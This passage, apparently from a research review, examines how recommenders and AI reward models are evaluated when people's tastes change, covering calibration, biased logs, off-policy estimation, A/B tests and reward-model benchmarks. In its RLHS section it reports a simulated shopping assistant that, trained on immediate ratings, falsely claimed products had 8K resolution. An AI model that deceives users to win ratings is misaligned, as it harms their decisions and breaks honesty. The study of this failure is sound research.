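Here *p(g)* is the share of genre *g* in the history, *q(g)* is its share in the list, and the sum runs over all genres. A perfect match scores 0, and higher scores are worse. The formula would give infinity if the list left out a genre the user had watched, so Steck blends the history's genre shares into the list's at a weight of 1% before calculating.

For the person with 70 romances and 30 action films, the scores are:

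| Mix of genres in the list | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 70% romance, 30% action | 0 |
| 90% romance, 10% action | about 0.15 |
| 50% romance, 20% action, 30% documentary | about 0.36 |
| 100% romance | about 1.13 |

The 1% blend changes the first three values by less than 0.01, but the last one depends on it.

The list with documentaries scores more than twice as badly as the one that cuts action films to a third of their usual share. Documentaries add nothing to the sum because their share of the history is zero, so the whole penalty comes from the space that romance and action lose. If a list gives a share *x* to new genres and keeps the old ones in proportion, its score is −ln(1 − *x*), about 0.11 for a tenth of the list and 0.36 for three tenths. The penalty is the same whether the person hopes to enjoy the new genre or would regret it.

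But a good reason to use calibration is that it protects minority interests. The romance-only list, which an accuracy test would favour, scores about three times worse on calibration than the list with documentaries. Accuracy tests also penalise this protection, as Steck found by re-ordering a recommender's suggestions to improve their calibration. A moderate adjustment improved the calibration score of the top ten from 0.68 to 0.27, while recall at 10 fell only from 0.209 to 0.199. At the much stronger setting that Steck used by default, the calibration score reached 0.05 and recall at 10 fell to 0.090. An evaluator who looked only at recall at 10 would reject those lists, even though they only restore interests the users already had.

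Steck also warns that calibrated recommendations may keep people in a filter bubble, where they see only more of what they have already chosen. The suggested solution is to change the target by blending the user's history with a mix that includes every genre:

new target = β × (general mix) + (1 − β) × (user's history)

Suppose there are only three genres, the general mix gives each an equal share, and β is 0.3. The target becomes 59% romance, 31% action and 10% documentary. The list with 30% documentaries now scores about 0.12, while the list that exactly matches the person's history scores about 0.37. This reverses the order of the two lists, so the penalty for a new genre comes from the choice of target rather than from the formula. Steck recommends the blended target for practical use but left it out of the experiments for simplicity. However, it makes room for every genre equally, including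 those the person doesn't want to explore.

The target doesn't have to come from a user's history. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos, 2023) defines it as how much of each genre a user wants to consume in the long run. That could include the viewer's wish for more documentaries, if someone could measure it. In practice, researchers usually estimate the target from the log, so a viewer with 190 thrillers among 200 films gets a target of 95% thrillers.

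### Calibrating to a taste that moves

A long history can also misrepresent what someone likes now. *Beyond Static Calibration* (Lin, Mansoury and colleagues, 2024) describes a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers, then about a year mainly on historical novels, and the last two on science fiction. If she read the same number of books each year, her full history is 70% thrillers. A list with no thrillers and the other two genres in the proportions of her last three years would score about 2.9 on Steck's formula against her full history, but 0 against those three years alone.

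To find out how much history to use, Lin and colleagues started with each user's most recent activity and added older activity step by step, training and scoring a recommender each time. On KuaiRec, a dataset from a short-video app, calibration was best with the last five days. On GoodReads, a dataset of book reading, it was best with the last three and a half years, and the length of the history mattered less.

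This is good evidence that no single window suits every service, but weaker evidence that the best window captures what people currently want. Lin and colleagues scored each window's recommendations on that window's data, so a good score means the recommender reproduced the recent mix well. They did not ask users whether they liked that mix. On GoodReads, accuracy kept improving as the history grew longer, so the two measures favoured different windows. Lin and colleagues call the work exploratory, and it covers 1,411 users of one service and 865 of the other, all chosen for being active.

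A short window also weakens the best argument for calibration, because it can drop the minority interests that Steck wanted to protect. Someone who watches one documentary a month would usually have none in a five-day history, so documentaries would disappear from the target. A window of any length also leaves out genres the person has not tried yet. Like the time-ordered accuracy tests, calibration to recent history can therefore reward a recommender for following a change that has begun, but not for helping to start one.

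Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) reviewed 53 papers in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey with the same main title as Steck's paper, and found that researchers typically treat the target mix of interests as static. A few researchers give more weight to recent choices, and one group trained a model to predict the user's future mix from how the past mix had changed. They also note that calibration can reduce variety for people whose histories contain only one interest.

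There is little evidence about real users. Of the 53 papers, 88% relied on logged data, 8% reported user studies and one reported a field test. In the field test, Klimashevskaia and colleagues calibrated a live service's recommendations by item popularity rather than genre. Less popular items got more exposure, and the click-through rate did not fall. The accuracy loss seen in logged data may therefore not always appear with real users. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach caution that live tests often last only a few weeks, which is too short to show how calibration affects what people watch or how satisfied they are in the long term.

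## What usage logs leave out

Accuracy tests and calibration both rely on the usage log as evidence of what a person likes. A log covers only the items the person came across, often because an earlier recommender showed them. If a service never offered a viewer history documentaries, her log would contain none, whether she would have liked them or hated them.

### How the earlier system shapes the record

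To score a recommended list, an evaluator has to mark each item as a hit or a miss. According to *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, evaluators commonly treat items without recorded feedback as irrelevant, which systematically biases the results. A film the viewer never saw but would have loved therefore counts as a miss, just like an unseen film she would have switched off.

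Jeunen (2019), in *Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems*, suggests using records of what a service displayed as well as what people clicked. Ignoring a documentary once is weak evidence that the viewer didn't want it, but if she passed over it on twenty evenings, she probably didn't. Display records would help with films she ignored but not with films the service never displayed.

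Even for items people saw, the log reflects whom the earlier system chose to show them to. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a short-video service that sometimes replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random. They compared the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos under both conditions. People watched 34% of a video on average when the usual system chose it, and 13% when it was chosen at random. A likely reason is that the usual system sends each video to people who will probably enjoy it, although the data do not include each video's position in the list, which could also have affected viewing. The order of video categories changed less, and seven of the ten most-watched were the same in both conditions.

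Test scores can also depend on what an earlier system recommended. Viadeo, a professional social network, ran two campaigns recommending skills for users to add to their profiles. In *Reducing Offline Evaluation Bias in Recommendation Systems*, De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2014) repeatedly scored two fixed lists of five skills over the 201 days around those campaigns. One list held the skills Viadeo recommended most, and the other held common skills it did not recommend. The first list's score rose by more than 25%, and the second's fell by 33%. The researchers chose the lists to demonstrate the effect, so its direction is unsurprising. But because the effect can be this large, a much smaller difference between two recommenders' scores may not show which is better.

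### When a popularity list beats a perfect recommender

Nobody has a complete record of what real people would like, so Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, simulated one. They generated the full set of items each artificial user liked, then a log of only those the user came across, either at random or with popular items more likely to appear. They tuned the simulation to resemble real data on films, music albums and video games. They then hid a fifth of each user's logged items and scored lists of 50 recommendations, repeating the process 100 times for each setting.

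One recommender was perfect because it could look up what each user truly liked. Another recommended the most popular items to everyone. The perfect recommender won at least 86% of the runs on every measure in nine of the twelve settings, but it lost every run on every measure in one setting based on MovieLens film ratings.

A perfect recommender can lose to a list of popular items because the test credits only the liked items in the log. Suppose a viewer would enjoy 400 films, the log contains 50 of them, and the evaluator hides 10 of those 50. A perfect recommender picks 50 films from the 360 she would enjoy that are not in the training data, and on average only 1.4 of its picks are among the hidden 10. A list of the 50 most popular films might include three of the hidden ones, since people tend to come across popular films. That list would score about twice as well even if she disliked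 half the films on it.

The MovieLens setting in which the perfect recommender always lost also matched the real MovieLens data worst, so it is weak evidence about actual film ratings. In the setting for Steam, a video game store, the winner depended on the measure. This result is more worrying because Tian and Ekstrand consider that setting their most realistic.

| Measure | Runs won by the perfect recommender |
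|---|---|
| Precision (share of the list that matches hidden items) | 100% |
| nDCG | 85% |
| Recall | 5% |
| Mean reciprocal rank (how near the top the first match appears) | 0% |

Precision and recall count the same matches, but recall divides that count by the number of items hidden for each user, so the popularity list must have done relatively well for users with short records.

Smucker and Chamani (2025), in *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, found a similar problem with real people. They gathered recommendations from 22 recommenders for 51 MovieLens users and asked each user how much they wanted to watch the suggested films. The users made 31,236 judgements of films they had not rated on the site. A list of the most-rated films ranked 11th out of 22 in an ordinary held-out test on the same people, but 19th when the researchers scored the recommenders by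 the users' own judgements.

These participants were enthusiasts who had rated an average of 1,425 films each. They judged films from a poster, a plot summary and similar details, and several found it hard to predict how they would rate a film they hadn't seen. Their answers fill in much of what the log leaves out about present interests, but are a poorer guide to what someone might grow to like, which a person may be unable to judge from a poster. Tian and Ekstrand's artificial users also had fixed tastes, so even with a complete record of their preferences, a documentary would count as a miss if the viewer did not like it yet.

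### Evidence that offline scores can work

Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable result in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* They tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments, first scoring them on an initial set of ratings, then letting them make recommendations to artificial users and retraining them as new ratings came in. In all six environments, recommenders with better nDCG or RMSE on the initial data generally earned higher ratings later. But beyond a certain point, further gains in nDCG improved those ratings little.

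However, Krauth and colleagues drew their initial pairs of users and items uniformly at random to remove the bias that an earlier recommender would introduce. Their result is good evidence that offline scores can be informative when the data are a fair sample, but it does not resolve Tian and Ekstrand's objection to ordinary logs.

In one of the environments, each recommendation made a user like that item's topic a little more and every other topic a little less, though too much of one topic in a short time bored them. A simple recommender that offered everyone the items with the highest average ratings had almost the same nDCG as random recommendations, but it went on to earn much higher ratings. When the researchers ran the same environment with fixed tastes, this advantage disappeared.

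The recommender's advantage came from changing what users liked. By the end, average liking for two of the topics had risen from about 3 to more than 4.5 on a scale that ran to about 5. The recommender's score on the initial test did not reflect this change. The simulation does not show that it should have, since the artificial users had no opinion about how their tastes should change.

In their comparison of sparse logs with denser feedback, Parajuli and colleagues used data from real people. For films, their dense data were Smucker and Chamani's judgements. For short videos, they used KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 people had each seen nearly all of 3,327 videos. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

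On MovieLens, the highest tau was 0.43, so the two rankings put just over 70% of pairs of recommenders in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The recommender that did best on the dense data ranked no higher than 23rd in any of the ordinary tests. On KuaiRec, tau ranged from −0.59 to −0.17 across the test designs, so the ordinary tests all did worse than guessing.

Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the KuaiRec result. They mention that the data were not in time order, which ruled out a time-ordered test, and that some of the recommenders had to treat viewing time as a rating. The result may therefore be partly specific to that dataset. Still, a company with only an ordinary log could not have told whether its ranking was roughly right, as on MovieLens, or closer to reversed.

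### Reweighting the log

If an evaluator knows how likely the old system was to show each item, they can correct for some of its influence. The usual method is inverse propensity scoring, which gives more weight to responses to items that the new system would show more often:

estimated value = (1 / n) × Σ [π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)] × r

Each of the *n* log entries has a context *x* (such as the user and the time of day), an item *a* that the old system showed, and a response *r*, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The old system would show that item in that context with probability π_old(a | x), and the new system would show it with probability π_new(a | x). If the new system would show an item twice as often as the old one, each response to it counts double.

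The best argument for such corrections is that they have worked. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) applied a related method, called replay, to logs from Yahoo's front page. Replay keeps only the visits in which the new system would have picked the article the visitor saw. They proved that replay's estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average, and found that the estimates agreed well with live tests.

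These methods work only if the old system had some chance of showing every item the new one would show. Otherwise, as Tian and Ekstrand point out, the log has no information about how people would respond. Jeunen adds that evaluators often don't know the old system's probabilities, and that the method loses its practical value if a system always makes the same choice in the same context. Very unequal probabilities also make the estimates unstable. If the old system showed a film once in 10,000 slots and the new one would show it in half of them, a single click would count as 5,000.

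Even when all the probabilities are known, the method assumes that people will respond to an item as they did before. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* that such an estimate can validly predict future performance only if the relevant distributions stay constant over time.

Suppose a log covers 10,000 slots. The old system filled 5% of them with documentaries and the rest with other films. Viewers clicked 10% of the documentaries and 20% of the other films. A new system would fill half the slots with documentaries. Each logged documentary click gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, so the 50 clicks become an estimated 500, which is still 10% of the 5,000 documentaries the new system would show.

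Now suppose that as viewers become familiar with documentaries, they start to click 40% of them. The true number of documentary clicks would be 2,000. In the table, viewers are assumed to keep clicking 20% of other films.

| | Documentary clicks | Other clicks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, from the log | 50 | 1,900 | 1,950 |
| New system, estimated | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| New system, if familiarity raises documentary clicks to 40% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
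| New system, if repetition lowers them to 2% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

An evaluator who trusted the estimate would reject the new system, although it would eventually get about 50% more clicks than the old one. A larger log would not help, because it would only measure the old 10% more precisely. The error can also go the other way, as in the last row, because inverse propensity scoring leaves out any effect of repeated exposure, good or bad. It has no built-in bias toward familiar items.

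*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "passive" change, which has outside causes, from "active" change, which the system's own past actions cause. For preferences, these correspond to drift and induced shift. Shimizu and colleagues' improved estimator uses recurring patterns, such as weekends and seasons, so it can predict next December partly from last December. If viewers have never had a feed that was half documentaries, the estimator has no such pattern to use.

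Chandak and colleagues try to predict active change as well. They illustrate the problem with a robot that earns 10 points a day by running and 8 by walking, but running wears out its motors. A method that treats the wear as if it would have happened anyway will have the robot run every day. Their method estimates how past actions affected later performance and assumes this relationship will stay the same. It also assumes the old system was reasonably likely to take any action the new one would take.

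To learn how familiarity affects viewers, a company generally has to show them the documentaries. In principle, an evaluator could instead give more weight to logged sequences in which viewers happened to see many documentaries in a row. But if the old system filled each slot independently, with a 5% chance of a documentary, it would produce ten in a row about once in ten trillion tries. The method would also multiply the ten weights, so one such sequence would count ten billion times.

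### What live tests add and how long they last

In an online experiment, or A/B test, some viewers, chosen at random, get a feed that is half documentaries, and the company measures how they respond. The company does not need to guess how viewers would respond to films they haven't seen, or know how likely the old system was to recommend each film. If familiarity raises clicks during the test, the result will include the increase.

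A/B tests typically last between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The paper cites a 2019 survey of 13 organisations in which most tests lasted two weeks or less.

The experts mostly thought that short tests point in the right direction. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that short tests work for ordinary product changes, but two months may be too short for someone to acquire a new taste. The experts also said that early and late results are more likely to conflict when a change affects content quality.

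| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent above the comparison group's after a year |

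A two-week test of any of these changes would probably have favoured the version that did worse later. These cases don't establish that anyone's tastes changed, since people may have returned more often because the service annoyed them less. In another YouTube experiment, more varied recommendations on the home page increased the number of people who watched something each day, and the effect was still growing after four months.

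Sigerson and colleagues also report that, on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size along an exponential curve, it would reach only about 28% of it by the end of a two-week test.

Some researchers try to project effects beyond the end of a test. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) compares people who have just entered a test with those who have been in it longer, then extends the trend. In one simulation, adding advertisements between streams raised clicks in the first week, but the projected long-term effect on people who stayed was close to zero. Total clicks over users' lifetimes fell because more people left. The method works for changes that have begun to appear during the test, but it cannot predict later ones, such as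 a taste for documentaries that starts to develop in the third month.

Running the test for longer would help, but companies are especially likely to end a test early if the new version is obviously doing badly. In the worked example, the documentary feed would get 1,500 clicks before familiarity had any effect, compared with 1,950 for the old feed. A company that saw clicks fall by 23% in the first week would probably stop the test before viewers had time to become familiar with documentaries.

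## What agreement with held-out human choices shows about a reward model

Companies can test a recommender on live users, at least for a few weeks. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, where users don't see it, so developers mostly judge it by how often it agrees with comparisons people made earlier. Changes in preference affect this score much as they affect a held-out test of a recommender. But many of the comparisons concern questions with a right answer, so the criticism of static preferences applies less to them.

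### From comparisons to an accuracy score

Each record used to train a reward model consists of a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Annotators usually make the choice, though sometimes another AI model does. To build one, developers take a language model and add a layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a single score. They fit the reward model to the records with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other.

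Fitting means making a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give the usual one:

loss = average of −ln P(chosen over rejected)

A comparison adds 0.69 to the training loss when both answers have the same score, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore reduces the loss most by correcting large mistakes.

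Developers measure a reward model's pairwise accuracy on comparisons they kept out of training. The model gets full credit for a comparison if it scores the chosen answer higher, whether by 0.01 or by 5, and half credit for a tie.

A reward model can score below 100% only because annotators disagree. If 60 out of 100 annotators prefer a short answer and 40 prefer a long one, a model that gives each answer a single score can match at most 60 of their labels. Annotators who contradict their own earlier choices lower this maximum further.

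### Labels without dates

A record of this kind has no field for who made the choice or when. Some datasets do keep a user identifier, but the standard loss doesn't use it. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* that annotators apply different standards, so pooling their labels produces inconsistent data. Pooling can also hide change completely. If ten annotators switch from preferring short answers to long ones and ten others switch the opposite way, the totals stay the same.

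Suppose that, for one question, people chose answer A over answer B 70 times a year ago and B over A 30 times this month. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels gives A a 70% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score lead of about 0.85. It would give the same result if people had been split 70 to 30 all along, or if everyone preferred A but chose B by mistake 30% of the time. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general weakness of such methods, which treat a change of preference as noise in the labels.

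Their remedy is to let the score depend on time and to give older labels less weight:

weight of a label = γ^age

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1, and the newest labels have an age of 0. With *γ* = 0.9 and age in months, each year-old choice of A has a weight of 0.28. The 70 old labels have a total weight of about 20, compared with 30 for the new ones, so the fitted chance that people prefer A falls from 70% to 40%.

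The method needs dated labels, and it discounts old labels that are still correct along with those that are out of date. Son and colleagues found that it did as well as the standard method when preferences were stable and much better when they changed. But they simulated the changes, for instance by labeling earlier data with one reward model and later data with another. Their experiments are good evidence that training can follow a change in preferences, but they don't show how much preferences change in real datasets.

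Annotators also usually choose between answers right after reading them, before anyone has acted on them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shopping assistant to see what difference this makes. A language model played customers who wanted a product with a particular feature and could learn only from the assistant which products had it. Customers scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

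When the customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, training on those ratings raised their satisfaction, but the average value of their decisions fell below zero. In one case, the assistant falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When the customers instead learned how their purchase had turned out before rating the assistant, both satisfaction and value rose. Liang and colleagues report that their method also improved satisfaction and value for human participants in an online study.

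A reward model that predicted the immediate ratings perfectly would have scored 100% on a held-out test and helped to train an assistant that misled people. The customers wanted 8K resolution throughout and only learned later that they didn't have it. A later label can therefore be better because the person knows more, even when their preferences haven't changed.

### Twenty reversed comparisons

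Suppose a woman often asks a chatbot about her health. She labels which answer she prefers in each of 100 pairs. Six months later she labels the same pairs again and reverses 20 of her choices. In each of those 20 pairs, she used to prefer an answer that listed its sources, and she now prefers a shorter one that does not. The table shows how three reward models would score on each set of labels.

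| Reward model | Accuracy on her first labels | Accuracy six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Matches all her first choices | 100% | 80% |
| Matches all her later choices | 80% | 100% |
| Matches her first choices except for 20 that she never reversed | 80% | 60% |

If a reward model gets one of the 20 reversed pairs right on one test, it gets that pair wrong on the other. An evaluator choosing a model today has only the first set of labels. On those labels, a model that fits the user's later choices scores the same as one that is simply wrong about 20 pairs.

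This is the simplest form of the penalty claim, but the first test may still pick the right model. If she will use the chatbot this month, a model that matches her later choices would favour answers she doesn't yet want. The test result becomes misleading when the evaluator treats it as a forecast for the next year.

A second round of labels would separate the last two models, but it would not show whether her change was a good one. She may have taken a course on reading medical research, started looking up studies herself and decided that the lists were padding. Or the chatbot may have assured her for six months that she didn't need to check anything, until she stopped wanting to. Only the first change would be reflective, but the 200 labels and all six percentages would be the same in both cases. Some of the 20 reversals could also be slips, and two rounds of labels cannot rule that out.

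Dating the labels would not solve this problem either, because the discount that Son and colleagues propose would move a reward model towards her new choices at the same speed in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator would need evidence from outside the comparisons, such as what the chatbot had told her and what she would say about the change once she knew.

### RewardBench 2 and the chatbots it predicts

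How much this matters depends on what the tests contain. RewardBench is a widely used test, and its second version, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 questions. About 70% of them are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. For most questions, the reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

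The questions fall into six domains. In mathematics, three of the four answers are incorrect. In factuality, three of the four contain errors, some of which the designers had a language model insert. In precise instruction following, the wrong answers break a rule that a program can check, such as not using the letter "u". In the focus domain, they answer a slightly different question. The safety questions test whether the reward model correctly favours refusal or help.

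The sixth domain, ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly favour one right answer over another. For example, the gap between its scores for red and green should be no larger than the gap between either colour and a wrong answer.

Malik and colleagues deliberately kept subjective preferences out of RewardBench 2. They left categories such as "subjective matters" out of the safety questions because people disagree about what a chatbot should do in those cases. In the relabelling example, the 20 reversed pairs would probably not have been in the benchmark, so the first two reward models would have got the same score. The penalty claim is therefore a weak objection to RewardBench 2, but a good score on the benchmark is also no evidence about how a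 reward model handles matters of taste.

The benchmark's designers checked whether its scores predict results in two common uses of a reward model. One is best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot produces several answers and the reward model picks the one to show. They had a chatbot write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, including school mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts best-of-N results, though mostly for tasks with right answers.

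Researchers used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the chatbot in small steps towards answers with higher reward-model scores. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests.

| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Chatbot's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 trained on deliberately flipped labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
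| 9 built from the chatbot's own family and trained on similar questions | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 2 from the same family but trained on different questions | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| 3 built from a different chatbot | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Across all 17 models, these scores have a correlation of about 0.72, but only because of the three deliberately bad models. Without them, the correlation is about −0.72, because the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the chatbot. Within the second group, a 19-point gap in benchmark scores made almost no difference to the result. Malik and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can rule out bad reward models, but that developers should copy a top scorer's training recipe rather than use the model itself.

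### When an accurate model teaches slowly

Mismatched model families are one reason why a reward model's accuracy may not predict training results. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that nearly equal scores are another. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces several answers, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. If the scores are nearly equal, training changes the chatbot very little.

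Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model could rank a chatbot's three most likely answers perfectly while scoring them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and give widely different scores only to answers the chatbot almost never produces. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by reward variance, the average squared distance from the mean score, weighted by how likely the chatbot is to give each answer. They show that the time needed to improve the chatbot by a set amount grows at least as fast as 1 / (variance)^(1/3), so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

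They then tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model to represent people's true preferences. They trained five less accurate reward models to imitate the original, and made a sixth by moving the original's scores closer together without changing their order. The sixth was 100% accurate, while the other five agreed with the true ranking on only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. Yet the language model improved significantly more slowly with the sixth than with the other five.

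After one pass through the training questions, the chatbot's improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation is partly a result of the design, since the researchers deliberately built an accurate but slow reward model. The average of variance and accuracy correlated with improvement more strongly than either alone, at 0.94. Accuracy still matters because training for long enough on an inaccurate reward model can make the chatbot worse by the true standard, even as its measured score rises.

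Reward variance also depends on the chatbot, because chatbots differ in which answers they are likely to give. In a further experiment with publicly available reward models, the best one differed from chatbot to chatbot, so a single ranking of reward models can't be right for every developer.

These results complicate the entrenchment claim, that choosing systems by such tests keeps people's preferences from changing. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N selection. Old labels then directly affect what people see, because the system shows the answer that ranks highest under those labels. In reinforcement learning, two reward models with the same accuracy can change a chatbot by very different amounts, so an accuracy score is a poor guide to how strongly past preferences will shape the chatbot.

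### Testing for one person's preferences

RewardBench 2 leaves out personal taste, which *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests directly. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, or society and culture. Each question comes with a rubric, a short list of things the user wanted the answer to cover. A language model wrote one answer to follow the rubric and another to avoid it. The reward model has to score the first answer higher.

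Human raters checked that the chosen and rejected answers differed mainly in how well they met the user's rubric. On a scale of 1 to 5, the chosen answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 on this measure, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. The rejected answers were also rated slightly less helpful in general, at 4.30 to 4.55 against 4.89 to 4.97. A reward model could therefore get some pairs right by favouring the more helpful answer, without detecting the user's personal preferences.

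Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any subject area, at 75.94%. In the main test, the reward models saw only the question and the answers, so scores above 50% came from preferences that many people share. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's profile and rubric, it chose correctly about 98% to 99% of the time. The hard part is evidently working out what a user wants, rather than recognising an answer that provides it. Adding the user's raw past questions made most kinds of reward model less accurate, but first turning those questions into a predicted rubric generally helped.

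Ma and colleagues also compared benchmark rankings with later results for six reward models. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for PPO. They describe the relationship as strong, and both correlations were higher than those for two earlier personalised benchmarks, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. But with six models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.89 before researchers would usually rule out chance.

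One 1.8-billion-parameter reward model accounts for much of the weakness of the correlations. It was the least accurate of the six on the benchmark but came second in both uses. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Five models are too few to tell whether the benchmark works apart from one odd case or fails to measure something important about that model.

Personalized RewardBench avoids pooling users together, but its data still lacks dates. It has only one question and one rubric per user, so it cannot show whether a reward model would detect a change in the user. HorizonBench tests AI assistants for this ability. If a user's rubric changed the next day, Personalized RewardBench would still score the old answer as correct.

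### Judgements that hardly depend on taste

Defenders of accuracy tests can reply that much of what reward models judge doesn't depend on taste. The correct answer to an arithmetic problem, for example, stays the same when a user's tastes change. A fixed reference helps on such tasks because a chatbot that persuaded a user to accept a wrong answer would still lose marks.

| Task | What makes one answer better | Would a change in the user's taste matter? |
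|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | A calculation, a proof or a test of the program | No |
| Following exact instructions | Whether the answer meets them | No, though the user may give different instructions |
| Questions of fact | The state of the world | No, though the facts can change |
| Responding to dangerous requests | Safety rules and social norms | Rarely |
| Length, detail and tone | What the reader finds useful | Often |
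| Fiction, recommendations and personal advice | The reader's tastes, aims and values | Often |

Dou and colleagues make a similar distinction for a practical reason. Developers can write rules that automatically check reasoning and code, but such rules are hard to write for open-ended work such as writing and translation. Developers don't need data on human preferences where a rule is enough, so reward models trained on human choices are most useful for open-ended tasks, where those choices are also most likely to go out of date.

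Similar accuracy scores can reflect different kinds of disagreement with human choices. In Dou and colleagues' comparison, leading earlier reward models agreed with the preferred answer 54.8% of the time in science and mathematics and 57.9% of the time in creative writing. The disagreements in science and mathematics are mostly mistakes, while some of those in creative writing may be reasonable differences of taste.

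Averaging the two kinds of task together can also hide a serious failure. Suppose that 60 of the woman's 100 comparisons depended on correctness and the other 40 on taste, and that all 20 of her reversals were about taste. Six months later, the reward model that matched her first choices would still score 80% overall, but it would match only half of her choices about taste, which is no better than guessing.

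Sorting questions isn't enough to separate accuracy from style, because a single comparison can involve both. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two answers about the function of mitochondria, one accurate and short, the other less accurate and full of unnecessary detail. A reward model scored them 1.23 and −0.92, which is the right order, but the scores don't show whether it favoured accuracy or brevity. If it favoured brevity, it would be wrong about a student who later wanted longer explanations, even though the original test would have counted its choice as correct.

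Huo and colleagues test six qualities separately, including correctness, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they keep the reward model fixed and train a small classifier on its internal representations to predict how people rated an answer. If the classifier succeeds, the reward model contains information about that quality, although it may not use it in its score. An evaluator could use this test to check whether a reward model distinguishes long answers from correct ones, but would still have to ask users which length they want now.

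## Benchmarks in which the user's preferences change

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model matches choices people made once. To test whether an AI assistant notices that a user has changed, an evaluator has to know when the change happened and what the user wants now. Evaluators can seldom learn either from real conversations, so several research groups have created simulated users whose preferences change.

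### How HorizonBench works

Li and colleagues built HorizonBench by setting the correct answers before generating the conversations. A program decides what each simulated user prefers and when those preferences change, and a language model then writes six months of conversation to match. The average history has about 4,300 turns and is roughly as long as a 400-page book.

Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate based on the 13-week survey of real people. If it does, two to five related preferences change together. A short conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences, but later conversations sometimes reveal them.

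One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that stories and imagery comfort her. That autumn her restaurant has a fire and later wins a heritage award, and by December she prefers step-by-step plans. The day before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt", and the model under test must pick the best of five replies. One tells a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, which fits her September preference. The correct reply gives three steps for the debate. The other three offer reflective questions, quick tips and sympathy.

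An award might not stop someone liking stories. To check 60 of the questions, Li and colleagues showed three people the user's earlier preference and what the user said about the event. At least two of the three chose the intended new preference on 86.7% of the questions. People can therefore usually infer the change, but the intended answer is doubtful for about one question in seven.

### Why some models score below chance

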